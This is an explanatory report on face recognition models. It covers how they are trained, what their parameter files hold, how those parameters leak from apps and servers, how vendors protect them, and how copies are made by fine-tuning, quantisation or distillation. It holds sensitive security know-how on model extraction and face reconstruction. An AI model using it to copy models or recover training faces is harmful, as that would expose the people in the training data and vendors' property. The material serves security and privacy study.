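# Copying face recognition models and reconstructing their training faces with full access to the parameters

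## How a face recognition model works and what its parameters hold

A face recognition model is a neural network that turns a photograph of a face into a short list of numbers. The lists should be similar for two photographs of the same person and different for photographs of different people. Phones use these models to unlock, airports use them to match travellers to their documents, and police use them to search photo archives. The network's behaviour depends on its parameters, tens of millions of numbers that its developers set by training it on photographs of real people. Anyone who has the parameters has a complete working model and some information about the people in those photographs, and could misuse them to copy the model or reconstruct faces. How far either misuse can go depends on how the model works and what its parameters contain.

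### From a photograph to a decision

A face recognition system works in two phases, which *50 Years of Automated Face Recognition* (Kim, Jain and Liu, 2025) calls enrolment and recognition. At enrolment, the system computes a list of numbers from a picture of a person and stores that list, the template, under the person's name. At recognition, it computes a new list from a new picture and compares it with what it has stored. Verification takes a single comparison, for example to check whether a traveller is the holder of a passport. Identification searches a whole gallery of templates, and the paper mentions a database reported to hold 50 billion faces.

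A detector finds the face in a photograph and marks five points, at the eyes, the nose and the corners of the mouth. Software then rotates, scales and crops the picture so that these points land in standard positions. The result is a square of 112 by 112 pixels with three colour values per pixel, or 37,632 numbers. Deng, Guo and colleagues prepared their images this way in *ArcFace* (2018), the paper that introduced the most familiar training method in the field, and *ExpFace* (2025) describes the same procedure.

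The crop goes into the backbone, a deep stack of layers that each compute weighted sums of the previous layer's outputs. The last layer outputs the embedding, usually a list of 512 numbers. A typical backbone is a 100-layer residual network, in which shortcut connections let signals skip some layers. OpenVINO, a toolkit for running trained networks, distributes one with 65.1 million parameters. Kim and colleagues count 43.6 million in the 50-layer version. The backbone blends all visible cues together, so no single number in the embedding stands for the width of the nose or the colour of the eyes, and such cues are hard to read back from the list.

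Comparison is the simple part. The system treats the two embeddings $a$ and $b$ as arrows and measures how nearly they point the same way, by cosine similarity:

$$S(a,b)=\frac{a\cdot b}{\|a\|\,\|b\|}$$

The result is 1 for arrows in the same direction, 0 for arrows at right angles and −1 for opposite ones. Suppose embeddings had three numbers instead of 512, and the stored template were (2, 1, 2). One visitor's photograph gives (1, 2, 2). Multiplying entry by entry and adding gives 2 + 2 + 4 = 8. Both arrows have length 3, so the similarity is 8/9, or 0.89, an angle of about 27 degrees. A second visitor's photograph gives (2, 1, −2), which also has length 3. The sum is 4 + 1 − 4 = 1, so the similarity is 1/9, or 0.11, an angle of about 84 degrees. The usage example for LibreYOLO's *librefacerec-l*, a freely downloadable model, uses a threshold of 0.4. With that threshold, the system accepts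 the first visitor and rejects the second.

The threshold is a setting of the system, separate from the network's weights. Raising it lets in fewer impostors but rejects more of the right people. To compare models fairly, researchers therefore fix the rate of false acceptances and measure the share of genuine pairs each model accepts. *Alpha Divergence Losses for Biometric Verification* (2025) gives false acceptance rates of one in 10,000 and one in 100,000 as the standard operating points on IJB-B and IJB-C, two test collections of uncontrolled photographs and video frames. At one in 10,000 on IJB-C, the best model in the journal version of *ArcFace* (Deng, Guo and colleagues, 2021) accepted 97.27% of genuine pairs.

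### Training on known people for use on strangers

To train a backbone, developers collect photographs labelled by person and put one extra layer on top of the network. This classification layer has one output per training identity. For $N$ people it is a table of 512 rows and $N$ columns, and column $W_j$ belongs to person $j$. The task during training is to name the person in each photograph. For a photograph of person $y$ with embedding $x$, the softmax cross-entropy loss measures the error:

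$$L_{\text{softmax}}=-\log\frac{e^{W_y^{T}x+b_y}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}e^{W_j^{T}x+b_j}}$$

Here $b_j$ is a constant for each person, commonly fixed at zero in face recognition models. The fraction is the probability that the network assigns to the right person. The loss is zero when that probability is 1 and grows as it falls. Each training step takes a batch of photographs, computes how a small change in each parameter would alter the loss, and changes every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. Deng and colleagues ran 180,000 steps on their larger dataset, with 512 photographs in each batch.

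The training task is closed-set, meaning that every photograph shows one of the $N$ known people. Once deployed on a phone or at a border gate, the model deals with people who were never in the training data, and the network has no output for them. *LVFace* (2025) formally states this open-set condition, in which no identity appears in both the training and test sets. Developers therefore discard the classification layer after training, keep the backbone, and rely on its embeddings to separate new people as well as they separated the training identities.

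With plain softmax loss, training has little left to correct once a photograph falls clearly on the right side of the boundary between two people, because the loss is then close to zero. This is enough for sorting people the model was trained on, but it leaves the embeddings of each person's photographs too scattered for comparing people it has never seen.

ArcFace makes the exercise harder on purpose. It first scales every embedding and every column $W_j$ to length 1, so that their product is simply $\cos\theta_j$, the cosine of the angle between them. Then it adds a margin $m$ to the angle for the right person only:

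$$L_{\text{ArcFace}}=-\log\frac{e^{s\cos(\theta_y+m)}}{e^{s\cos(\theta_y+m)}+\sum_{j\neq y}e^{s\cos\theta_j}}$$

Deng and colleagues set the scale $s$ to 64 and the margin to 0.5 radians, about 29 degrees. If a photograph is 50 degrees from its own person's column and 70 degrees from that of a single rival, the loss without a margin is about four billionths, so training would leave the photograph where it is. The margin raises the 50 degrees to nearly 79 in the loss calculation, which is more than the rival's 70. The loss is then about 9.3, and training keeps pulling the photograph towards its own person's column. In their runs, the angle between a photograph and its own column started at around 90 degrees and ended at around 30.

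Margin losses moderately improve accuracy on people who were not in the training data. With the same backbone and training data, Deng and colleagues raised verification accuracy on AgeDB-30, a test with large age gaps between photographs, from 92.33% with plain softmax to 95.15% with a margin loss, which removes more than a third of the errors. On the easier test LFW (Labeled Faces in the Wild), where there was little room to improve, accuracy rose from 99.08% to 99.53%. Margin losses still give the best results, according to Kim and colleagues.

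ArcFace training also pulls each column $W_j$ towards the middle of person $j$'s embeddings, a side effect that matters more for privacy. Deng and colleagues measured an average angle of 14 degrees between the two, compared with 44 degrees for the same normalised loss without a margin. An ArcFace classification layer is therefore close to a table of average templates, one for every person in the training set. Some models never had such a table because their developers used triplet loss, which compares three photographs at a time (two of one person, one of another) and needs no classification layer.

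### What a model file contains

Developers using PyTorch, a popular neural network framework, usually save a model as a table that lists each layer by name with its numbers. The framework's tutorial, *Saving and Loading Models* (Inkawhich, 2018), explains that this table holds the weights and biases that training adjusted, along with some quantities that training only recorded. The file for a 100-layer ArcFace backbone is about 250 megabytes.

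The recorded quantities come from batch-normalisation layers, which keep the signals inside a deep network on a steady scale. Such a layer takes each channel (one of the many parallel streams of signals in the network), subtracts a mean $\mu$ and divides by a standard deviation:

$$\hat v=\frac{v-\mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+\epsilon}}$$

with $\epsilon$ a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. During training, $\mu$ and the variance $\sigma^2$ come from the current batch of photographs, and the layer keeps a running average of both. In use, there may be only one photograph to process, so the layer falls back on the stored averages, as PyTorch's *Source code for torch.nn.modules.batchnorm* shows. Nobody can strip these numbers out without breaking the model, and they are a statistical record of how the training faces looked to each layer. They pool everybody, so no person has an entry of their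 own. They are informative all the same. MS1MV3, a training set of celebrity photographs, includes many grey pictures, and when Deng and colleagues used the stored averages to help generate faces from a model trained on it, some of the faces came out without colour.

The classification layer is not always in the file, because a deployed product does not need it and it is large. It has about 48 million numbers for the 93,000 people of MS1MV3. For the two million people of WebFace42M, the largest public training set, it has just over a billion, some sixteen times the size of the backbone. Files saved during training, called checkpoints, do include the layer, because a developer needs it to resume training. Inkawhich notes that checkpoints also store the state of the optimiser (the procedure that adjusts the parameters) and are often two to three times the size of the model alone. Some developers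 publish them without removing anything. *CASIA-WebFace ArcFace Face Verification Models*, a small project on the sharing site Hugging Face, offers checkpoints that contain the backbone, the ArcFace classification layer and the optimiser state, and tells users to load only the backbone.

The weight tables contain no photographs or names. Each column of the classification layer is identified only by its position, so linking column 4,217 to a named person requires either the developer's label list or a reconstructed face that someone can recognise.

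### Training identities and enrolled people

The people whose photographs trained a face recognition model are usually different from the people whom a system built on it can recognise. When a company buys a recognition system and enrols 300 employees, it adds 300 templates to a database and changes no parameter of the network. In the usage example for LibreYOLO's model, the user enrols "alice" from two photographs, and her template goes into a gallery separate from the downloaded weights. The photographs of celebrities in a public training set, however, affect the parameters of every model trained on it, wherever that model is used.

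The groups can overlap, for instance when a vendor fine-tunes a model on its customers' photographs. Testers try to keep them separate. *Distributed Arcface Training in Pytorch*, a public code base for training these models, uses one test set of non-celebrities because public training sets consist mostly of celebrities. The distinction matters because a leaked model file exposes the training identities, while a leaked template database exposes the people enrolled in it.

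### White-box and black-box access

White-box access means having a model's architecture and all its parameters, which lets the holder compute outputs, internal activations and gradients. Black-box access means only being able to send inputs and see outputs. The output might be an embedding, a similarity score or just a yes or no, and which of these it is matters a good deal to an attacker. *DiffUMI* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a study of face reconstruction, distinguishes white-box attackers, who have access to gradients, from black-box attackers, who can only query the model.

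A gradient is a list of slopes. Training uses the slopes of the loss with respect to the parameters, whereas an attacker keeps the parameters fixed and computes the slopes of some score with respect to the input picture. These slopes show whether slightly increasing each of the 37,632 pixel values would raise or lower the score, and by how much. An attacker who has the parameters can compute them all with one backward pass through the network. The simplest black-box substitute is to alter one value at a time and query the model after each change, which takes 37,632 queries, plus one for the unaltered picture, before the attacker can take a single step. More efficient query methods need far fewer, but they work from estimates. White-box access also exposes the stored batch-normalisation averages and the signals in the middle layers, which don't appear in any output.

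Full access to a model includes only the parameters stored in its file. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2024) point out in *Inference Attacks Against Face Recognition Model without Classification Layers* that a realistic attacker gets only the backbone, whereas almost all earlier attacks on face recognition models relied on the classification layer. Results obtained with that layer may therefore not carry over to a deployed model.

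### Generators and datasets

Most reconstruction methods use a second network, a generator, to make pictures. Its input is the latent code, typically a list of random numbers, and a generator trained on enough faces turns nearly any such list into a plausible face of no particular person. StyleGAN, the most common generator in this field, first converts a random code $z$ into an intermediate code $w$, in which different features of the face are easier to vary separately, and then builds the picture from $w$. It is a generative adversarial network (GAN), meaning its developers trained it against another network that classified pictures as real or generated. Diffusion models make a picture by removing noise step by step, and their latent code can be as large as the picture itself; the one in Wang and colleagues' method has 3 × 256 × 256 entries. Wang and colleagues tabulate twenty reconstruction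 methods, of which twelve use a GAN and four use a diffusion model. A search over raw pixels can end in a pattern that scores highly but looks like static. If the attacker varies the latent code instead, passing the gradient back through the picture into the generator, the search mostly stays among plausible faces. A generator used this way is called a generative prior.

Researchers reuse the same few collections of photographs. CelebA, with about 200,000 pictures of some 10,000 celebrities, and FaceScrub, with about 100,000 photographs of 530 people, often supply the "private" training identities in reconstruction experiments. FFHQ (Flickr-Faces-HQ) has 70,000 high-resolution faces without identity labels, and researchers use it mainly to train generators. CASIA-WebFace, with half a million images of 10,000 people, is the small standard set for training recognition models, and MS1M (MS-Celeb-1M)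 is the large one. The raw version of MS1M has about 10 million web images of 100,000 celebrities, with roughly half the labels wrong. The cleaned version, MS1MV3, has 5.1 million images of 93,000 people. Kim and colleagues note that its creators withdrew MS-Celeb-1M because the people in it had not consented, but *ExpFace* and *Alpha Divergence Losses for Biometric Verification* still report models trained on MS1MV3 in late 2025.

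### Extraction and inversion

Model extraction means making a model that reproduces the target model's behaviour. Someone who already has the file, through a leak, a theft or the owner's publication, can simply duplicate it. Someone who wants a copy with different parameters can instead use distillation, which trains a substitute (the student) to give the same embeddings as the original (the teacher). Model inversion uses a trained model to reconstruct what its training data looked like, in this case the face of a training identity. A typical white-box attack starts from a random latent code, generates a face, runs it through the target model, and follows the gradient until the model's output matches the output for the chosen person. Template inversion, which starts from a stored embedding, is a separate attack because it can reveal an enrolled person who was never in the training data. The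 names are not used consistently in the literature, and Wang and colleagues also call their reconstruction from embeddings "model inversion".

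## How model parameters reach outsiders and how developers keep them secret

White-box copying and inversion both require someone other than the developer to have the parameters. The developer may have published them or shipped them in a phone app, from which a user can extract them. An employee or an intruder may take them from the developer's servers. Someone with access to the hardware may be able to infer them from side channels, which are physical traces of a computation such as its timing or power consumption. Most of the evidence on face models involves published parameters or apps.

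### Published weights

Outsiders can get parameters without an attack when developers publish them. The OpenVINO and LibreYOLO backbones and the CASIA-WebFace checkpoints are free to download. Developers have good reasons to publish weights, since other people can then check their results and build on a backbone that would be expensive to train again. Anyone who downloads the file has full white-box access. A licence may forbid commercial use, but it does not limit what they can compute, and taking down the download page later does not remove existing copies.

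### The 2020 study of phone apps

A model that works without a network connection must be stored on the user's phone. *Mind Your Weight(s)* (Sun, Sun and colleagues, 2020) was the first large study of how well app developers protect such models. Its numbers describe the app markets of that time, but later papers still cite them.

Sun and colleagues collected 46,753 Android apps, 12,711 of them from Google Play and the rest from two Chinese markets. A program unpacked each app, searched it for traces of known machine learning software and picked out the files that looked like models. It then measured each file's entropy, meaning how unpredictable its bytes are, to detect encryption. Encrypted bytes look random, so an encrypted file scores close to the maximum of 8, while ordinary model files mostly scored between 3.5 and 7.5. The program found 1,468 apps with models on the device, and 602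 of them (41%) had no encryption, so anyone could copy their models by unpacking the app. On Google Play only 26% of the apps with models encrypted them, compared with 66% on the larger Chinese market. The researchers counted obfuscated but unencrypted models as unprotected, because obfuscation makes a model harder to understand without preventing its reuse.

They then tried to recover encrypted models by running 82 of the apps on their own phones and looking for the decrypted model in memory. Many apps first required a local phone number or bank account, and the team got only 29 to run their models. It recovered models from 18 of those, which the paper gives as 66%, although 18 out of 29 is 62%. This share is not a good estimate for protected apps in general, because it covers only the apps that the team managed to operate, and the team had picked the Chinese ones partly for their popularity.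 The method was also deliberately simple, and a more skilled attacker would presumably have recovered more models.

In 12 of the 15 cases that the paper lists, the app freed the memory holding the decrypted model without wiping it first, which left the model intact and easy to extract. One loan app encrypted each of its models, packed them into an archive and encrypted the archive as well, but the team still recovered the models. Vendors sell the same model to many customers, so the models from those 18 apps turned up in a total of 347 apps.

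Faces were the most common subject. Sun and colleagues counted 872 apps with liveness detection (which checks that the camera sees a live person and not a photograph), 620 with face tracking and 294 with face recognition, though apps that use several software frameworks may be counted more than once. Ten of the 15 recovered models in their list deal with faces: four track them, two find them in a picture, two test for liveness and two apply camera filters. None is labelled "face recognition", although the paper's abstract includes face recognition among the uses of the recovered models. The list gives only one model per app, so it may have left out a recognition model. The study therefore shows that the protection used by face recognition vendors failed for their other face models, and it would probably have failed for a backbone too.

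The same study found some evidence of unlicensed use. In 60 cases, apps from different companies shared one licence for a vendor's models, and one of these licences served 12 companies. Companies have a clear motive to share, since Face++, a Chinese face recognition vendor, charged $50,000 to $200,000 a year for an offline licence and could not see how many devices were running its software offline. Sun and colleagues think illegal use is likely, but a contractor that builds apps for several clients could leave the same pattern. Copying a licence file is also not the same as stealing parameters. When the team alerted 12 companies whose models it had obtained, five replied, and two of those said they had no practical way to protect their models.

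### Later app studies

The share of protected models depends a good deal on which apps researchers examine. The survey *SoK* (Nayan, Guo and colleagues, 2024) describes a 2019 study that took 211 models from 16,500 Google Play apps and found that only 19.2% of the models were encrypted. Huang, Hu and Chen (2021), in *Robustness of on-device Models*, searched 62,822 Google Play apps for models in TFLite, Google's format for phones, and extracted 267 from 101 apps. Of these, 182 were identical copies of models from Google's own vision software. They also found seven other pairs of identical models in different apps, including one pair of face detectors. Comparing the files cannot show whether the developers started from the same public model or one took it from the other.

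Attackers can also use a protected model without extracting its parameters. *DeMistify* (Ren, Zuo and colleagues, 2024) presents a tool that finds the parts of an app that load and run the model, then calls them with inputs of the attacker's choice. Licence checks and decryption proceed as usual because the app's own code performs them. The tool worked on 1,250 of 1,511 popular apps (83%), in versions from September 2021. Custom file formats gave little protection, since 88% of the 821 apps that used them were vulnerable. The paper's worked example is a finance app with more than 100,000 installations that logs users in by their faces. The attacker gets black-box access with no limit on the number of queries. This is enough to train an imitation, but it doesn't reveal gradients or stored averages, so the 83% is not the share of apps whose parameters can be extracted.

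More recent work has added cases but few new counts of unprotected models. *THEMIS* (2025), a paper on marking phone models, says that most are unprotected, but it still relies on *Mind Your Weight(s)* and similar studies for this claim. *Breaking SafetyCore* (2025) describes how researchers recovered the model used by SafetyCore, an Android component that classifies images on the phone, from its files without having to run it. In *SoK*, a survey of attacks and defences for AI on phones, Huang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) consider taking a model from one's own device among the more practical attacks, though they note that custom encryption and unusual software can still make recovery hard.

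A model taken from a phone may need to be converted before it gives full white-box access. TFLite files are made for running a model and lack what is needed to compute gradients, so *Smart App Attack* (Huang and Chen, 2022) called access to them "grey-box". The files still contain all the parameters, and the 2026 survey by Huang and colleagues describes two tools that convert them back into a form that supports gradients.

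### Compiled models

Some developers go further and compile the model. A deep learning compiler such as TVM translates the network's layers into an ordinary machine-code program, so there is no longer a model file to copy. *NeuroDeX* (Li, Meng and colleagues, 2025) showed how to reverse this. The tool it describes first uses standard software to turn the machine code into more readable code. A large language model helps identify the operation each function performs, such as convolution or pooling. The tool then runs the program, observes how data passes between the functions, and rebuilds the network with its weights.

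Li and colleagues tested the tool on 96 compiled programs made from 12 networks. For 88 of them, the rebuilt network was nearly identical to the original after they had corrected some errors, a few by hand. The other eight were quantised, meaning the compiler had rounded the weights to small whole numbers to save memory. The rebuilt versions of these gave the same top answer as the original, out of 1,000 classes, for 72% of test images on average and 26.4% in the worst case. Training a network of the same design from scratch, on the same 5,000 images the tool had used, reached at most 0.6%.

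The only face model among the 12 classified facial expressions. But the tests included residual networks with 18 and 34 layers, and an ArcFace backbone is usually a deeper network of that family, so an unquantised one could probably be recovered too. It's less clear what 72% agreement on class labels would mean for a quantised backbone, because its embeddings have to be accurate enough to compare strangers.

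### Servers, insiders and side channels

An attacker can get more from a developer's servers than from any phone. The servers hold training checkpoints, which include the classification layer, and quite possibly the training photographs. An intruder who obtained the photographs would not need to reconstruct the faces. Studies of apps cannot measure the risk of a server breach, and the 2026 survey by Huang and colleagues leaves out attacks on cloud servers.

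A leak at a face recognition company does not always expose the model's parameters. Source code reveals the architecture and training procedure, but its holder would still have to collect millions of photographs and train a model. A template database does not contain the network.

Side channels have so far revealed more about a network's architecture than about its parameters. *Protecting On-Device AI Inference* (Tsiatsikas, Fakis and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that infers the architecture and the size of the input images by observing a device's shared cache memory. This information made later extraction up to 5.8 times more effective. Another attack timed each operation on a phone's graphics processor and identified architectures with 97.2% accuracy, even when the developer had disguised the names of the operations. Neither result is very alarming for face recognition, because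 the architecture is often a standard residual network that an attacker could guess.

Claims that side-channel attacks can also recover the weights are hard to verify. Nayan and colleagues list 14 attacks that use hardware signals or traffic between parts of a device. Only three had public code, and the team could reproduce two of them. One recovers only the architecture, and the other aims to imitate the model's behaviour. *SoK: Neural Network Extraction Through Physical Side Channels*, a 2024 survey that included experiments on a commercial AI chip, also found practical limitations. The 2026 survey by Huang and colleagues cites no side-channel attack specifically on a face recognition model. Reading a phone's model from memory is usually much easier than using a side-channel attack.

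### Encryption and obfuscation

Encryption at rest protects the model file in the app package and in the phone's storage. It adds little overhead and stops people who only unpack the app. But the processor needs the real weights, so the app has to decrypt them before use, and anyone with full control of the phone can then read them from memory. *Breaking SafetyCore* points out that downloading the model for each use, without storing it, has the same weakness. A custom file format adds some work for the attacker, but Sun and colleagues note that it loses much of its value once an insider leaks the documentation.

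Obfuscation leaves the model readable but disguises it by renaming layers, hiding parameters inside program code or adding layers that do nothing useful. The 2026 survey by Huang and colleagues gives figures for several tools. ModelObfuscator slows a model by only about 1%, but it needs about 20% more memory and adds between 3 and 60 megabytes to the app. Its developers later found that an attacker could undo the disguise by observing the model while it ran. Their next tool, DynaMO, reduced the share of weights that such an attacker could extract from 98.8% to 52.5%, which is still a serious loss, and needed 28% more memory. Any disguise has limits because the disguised model has to compute the same function as the original, and an attacker can work from its intermediate results.

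Compiling a model also disguises it, but *NeuroDeX* has greatly weakened this protection. Li and colleagues say obfuscating the compiled program would hinder their tool. But deep learning compilers don't offer obfuscation, and it could make the model slower and less accurate.

Another approach ties the model to one app. MMGuard, also in the 2026 survey, alters the model so that a stolen copy is useless without a key derived from the app's signature. MMGuard could protect 37 of 43 apps and made start-up 50 to 69% slower, or 449 milliseconds on average. But its check runs on the attacker's phone, where the attacker can study or change it.

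### Secure hardware

A trusted execution environment is a part of the processor whose memory even the phone's operating system cannot access. If the whole model runs there, the decrypted weights never appear in ordinary memory, which removes the main weakness of encryption. This is the strongest protection available on a device, but it is hard to use for large networks. *Amulet* (2025) notes that the secure memory may be too small for a model with many parameters, and a 100-layer ArcFace backbone takes up about 250 megabytes. Secure areas also have poor access to the graphics processor, which 54% of the apps with models in *Mind Your Weight(s)* used for speed.

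Most designs therefore split the model and protect only part of it. NNSplitter moves just 0.002% of the weights into secure hardware and leaves the rest outside in a damaged state. For a backbone with 65.1 million parameters, that would be about 1,300 weights. In its tests, the part left outside was only 10% accurate on its own. TensorShield shields only the most critical parts of the network, which protects the model almost as well as shielding all of it and runs up to 25 times faster than earlier secure designs. However, the exposed part of a split model may reveal something about the hidden part, and *Amulet* lists both direct and indirect leakage among the drawbacks of current methods.

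Developers can also disguise the weights inside the secure area, let the graphics processor do the heavy computation on the disguised version, and restore the correct results inside the secure area. According to the 2026 survey by Huang and colleagues, an attack on language models called ArrowMatch recovered private weights by comparing the disguised ones with those of a public model. A face recognition vendor that fine-tunes a public backbone might be exposed to the same kind of comparison. The paper that introduced ArrowMatch also proposed a defence, ArrowCloak, with an overhead of 46%. The survey listed ArrowCloak as a countermeasure in July 2026, but in August *Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure* (2026) presented an attack on it.

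Few app developers can use these protections yet. According to the survey, phones lack a widely adopted system for running models in secure hardware without extra work by the developer, and such a system would have to support many model formats and chips.

### Keeping the model, or part of it, off the device

If the model runs on a server, users never receive the model file. The phone sends a photograph and receives an answer, so its owner has only black-box access. Nayan and colleagues describe the drawbacks as delay and the need to send private data, here people's faces, over the network. The vendor also has to pay for the servers, and the system stops working without a connection. An attacker can still train an imitation from the server's answers, and the parameters can still leak through a break-in or through the people who run the server.

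In 2020, developers mostly did not use this protection for face recognition. Sun and colleagues found 1,341 apps that used models on the servers of Google, Amazon or Baidu, nearly as many as the apps that had models on the phone. The server models handled tasks such as speech and text recognition. The team found none in a security-critical role, whereas face recognition and liveness detection ran on the phone. The search covered only those three providers, so it would have missed a vendor that ran its own servers.

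The easiest measure is to withhold the classification layer, which contains a near-average template of each training identity, because a deployed system works without that layer. This does not prevent copying, since a competitor would want the backbone. It also protects only partly against inversion, because some attacks need only the backbone. The developer must also remember to remove the layer from every file it releases, including checkpoints published for research.

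## Replicating a model whose parameters are known

Anyone who has a model's file can duplicate it, so it is not obvious why copying such a model should need a method. *I Know What You Trained Last Summer* (Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber, 2023), a survey of more than 100 papers on model stealing and its defences, concludes that an attacker with white-box access has no reason to steal the model, but mentions that such an attacker may still want the settings the developer used in training. Training ends where the slopes of the loss are close to zero, and for some models this gives equations from which the attacker can calculate how strongly the developer penalised large weights.

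A company may want a copy that differs from the original, such as a smaller model for a cheaper phone or one that works better with its own cameras. A thief may want to change the copy to hide where it came from. *StegGuard* (2023), a paper on recognising stolen encoders (networks that output embeddings), describes an insider who takes the whole network with its weights, then fine-tunes or prunes it to avoid the owner's checks.

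Researchers disagree about whether copying a model whose parameters are known counts as extraction. *A Systematic Review on Model Watermarking for Neural Networks* (Boenisch, 2020) uses "stealing" for theft with either white-box or black-box access and keeps "extraction" for copying through queries. *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (Wang and Luan, 2026) also defines extraction as replication through a limited number of queries. *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) calls black-box queries the typical route but includes attacks that use side channels. *Sample Correlation for Fingerprinting Deep Face Recognition* (Guan, Liang and colleagues, 2024) counts fine-tuning, pruning or distilling a model with access to all its parameters as model stealing.

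The narrow definition suits research on paid online services, where the number of queries is the attacker's main cost. But it would leave out the simplest way to steal a face model inside a phone app. This report therefore uses "extraction" broadly, to mean copying a model by any method.

### Four degrees of likeness

*High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes copies by how closely they resemble the target. An exact copy has the same architecture and the same value for every weight. Queries can't guarantee an exact copy, because many different sets of weights compute the same function. For example, the common ReLU activation passes positive signals on and blocks negative ones, so doubling a ReLU neuron's incoming weights and bias and halving its outgoing weights leaves the network's output unchanged. Reordering the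 neurons in a layer, along with their connections, doesn't change the output either.

A model altered in this way is functionally equivalent to the original, meaning it gives the same output for every input. Someone with the file can easily make one that shares almost no weights with the original. Jagielski and colleagues also prove that checking two networks for functional equivalence is NP-hard in general, even when both sets of weights are known, so no known method is fast in every case.

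A high-fidelity copy agrees with the target on realistic inputs, including those that the target gets wrong. A task-accurate copy only has to perform the task equally well, and it may make different mistakes. Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber (2025), in *Attackers Can Do Better*, give the usual measures. For $n$ test inputs $x_i$ with correct answers $y_i$, a target $f$ and a copy $\hat f$,

$$\text{accuracy}=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbb 1\big[\hat f(x_i)=y_i\big],\qquad \text{fidelity}=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbb 1\big[\hat f(x_i)=f(x_i)\big]$$

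where the bracket counts 1 if the equation holds and 0 if it does not. Suppose the target and the copy each judge 95 out of 100 pairs of faces correctly. If they make the same five mistakes, fidelity is 100%. If they make different mistakes, they disagree on ten pairs and fidelity is 90%, although the copy's accuracy is the same in both cases.

A target's mistakes are harder to copy than its correct answers. In *Attackers Can Do Better*, copies of three classifiers of small object pictures, made using only the labels the classifiers returned, reproduced the correct labels much better than the wrong ones. Randomness in training also limits how closely a copy can match its target. Jagielski and colleagues repeatedly trained copies of a clothing classifier on the same data and measured agreement of 93.4% on test pictures. Fixing the random starting weights and the order of the training data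 raised it only to 93.7%, because the graphics processors introduced small variations. On inputs of pure noise, agreement was between 59% and 66%. Someone who has the parameters can avoid this problem by starting from the target's own weights.

### The same decisions with different templates

How closely a copy of a face model matches the original also depends on whether "output" means the decision or the embedding. Suppose embeddings had only two numbers, and the original model gives (1, 0) for a person's enrolment photograph and (0.8, 0.6) for a later one. Both have length 1, so their cosine similarity is 1 × 0.8 + 0 × 0.6 = 0.8, and a system with a threshold of 0.4 accepts the person.

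Suppose a copy rotates every embedding by 90 degrees. It gives (0, 1) and (−0.6, 0.8) for the same photographs, and their similarity is 0 × (−0.6) + 1 × 0.8 = 0.8 again. Rotation leaves the angles between embeddings unchanged, so the copy makes the same decision as the original on every pair of photographs and is functionally equivalent as a verifier. It is not functionally equivalent as a backbone, because its embeddings don't match the original system's templates. The stored template is (1, 0), and its similarity to the copy's embedding of the later photograph is −0.6, so the system rejects the right person.

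Someone who has both models can fix this by running the same photographs through each and solving for the rotation between the two sets of embeddings. Even models developed separately may be partly compatible. *Do Not Return Similarity* (2019), a paper on recovering faces from similarity scores, reports that the embedding spaces of different face models are parallel to some extent, which let attackers use their own model in place of the target's.

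### Fine-tuned, pruned and quantised copies

Fine-tuning starts from the copied weights and continues training on new photographs. Guan and colleagues tried it on a model that recognises emotions in KDEF, a collection of posed facial expressions. They gave half of the training pictures to the model's owner and half to the attacker. The owner's model was 86.19% accurate. Fine-tuning only the copy's last layer raised accuracy to 88.14%, and fine-tuning all the layers raised it to 90.41%. The second copy was not fully faithful to the original, because a 4.2-point difference in accuracy means that the two models disagree on at least 4.2% of the pictures. Fine-tuning a face backbone can also shift its embeddings, and the further they move, the worse they match templates from the original.

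Pruning removes the parts of a network that contribute least, but it can still greatly reduce accuracy. On KDEF, accuracy fell to 80.96% at the lightest setting Guan and colleagues tried and to 69.19% at the heaviest. In *Dreaming to Distill*, Yin, Molchanov and colleagues (2019) removed 20% of the filters (small pattern detectors) from a 50-layer network that recognises 1,000 kinds of object, and accuracy fell from 76.1% to 16.6%. Training the pruned network to imitate the original on 100,000 real images raised accuracy to 74.9%. A heavily pruned copy is therefore usually distilled as well.

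Quantisation rounds the weights to save memory. Going from 32 bits per weight to 8 shrinks a backbone to about a quarter of its size. Yin and colleagues describe a method, ZeroQ, that quantised several image networks with an accuracy loss of less than 0.2%. Rounding changes the outputs, so a quantised copy is not functionally equivalent to the original. If the rounding is fine enough, though, the embeddings should move only slightly, and decisions should change only for pairs close to the threshold. Of the three, a quantised copy is probably the most faithful and the most likely to work with existing templates.

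### Distilling a face model

To distil a face model, the copier runs each photograph through both teacher and student and adjusts only the student until the embeddings agree. The student can have a different architecture from the teacher. Mishra and Uikey (2025), in *Unified Knowledge Distillation Framework*, set out the standard loss. For a batch of $m$ photographs with teacher embeddings $t_i$ and student embeddings $s_i$, it is

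$$L_{\text{embed}}=\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^{m}\left\|\frac{t_i}{\|t_i\|}-\frac{s_i}{\|s_i\|}\right\|^2=\frac2m\sum_{i=1}^{m}(1-\cos\theta_i)$$

where $\theta_i$ is the angle between the two embeddings of photograph $i$. The second form follows because the squared distance between two arrows of length 1 is $1+1-2\cos\theta$. If the teacher gives (1, 0) and the student (0.8, 0.6), the squared distance is 0.04 + 0.36 = 0.4, which is also 2 × (1 − 0.8). The loss ignores the lengths of the embeddings, as the recognition system does when it compares them.

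This loss ties the student to the teacher's directions. The rotated copy above would score 2 on every photograph, since each of its embeddings is at right angles to the teacher's. Mishra and Uikey also use a loss that depends on the similarities between photographs:

$$\Delta=\frac{1}{mq}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\sum_{j=1}^{q}\big|S_t(i,j)-S_s(i,j)\big|$$

Here $S_t(i,j)$ is the teacher's cosine similarity for photographs $i$ and $j$, $S_s(i,j)$ is the student's, and $q$ is the number of recent photographs kept in memory for comparison. With their settings, each training step compares 64 photographs with 192 others, or 12,288 pairs. The rotated copy would have a $\Delta$ of zero, so a student trained on $\Delta$ alone could learn the teacher's decisions without becoming compatible with its templates.

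To use the teacher's templates, a student only needs embeddings fairly close to the teacher's. Mishra and Uikey set a target similarity of 0.9 between teacher and student, which is an angle of about 26 degrees. Two photographs of one person with a similarity of 0.8 are about 37 degrees apart. If the teacher embedded one photograph and the student the other, the two embeddings would be at most 63 degrees apart, a similarity of at least 0.46, so a system with a threshold of 0.4 would still accept the person.

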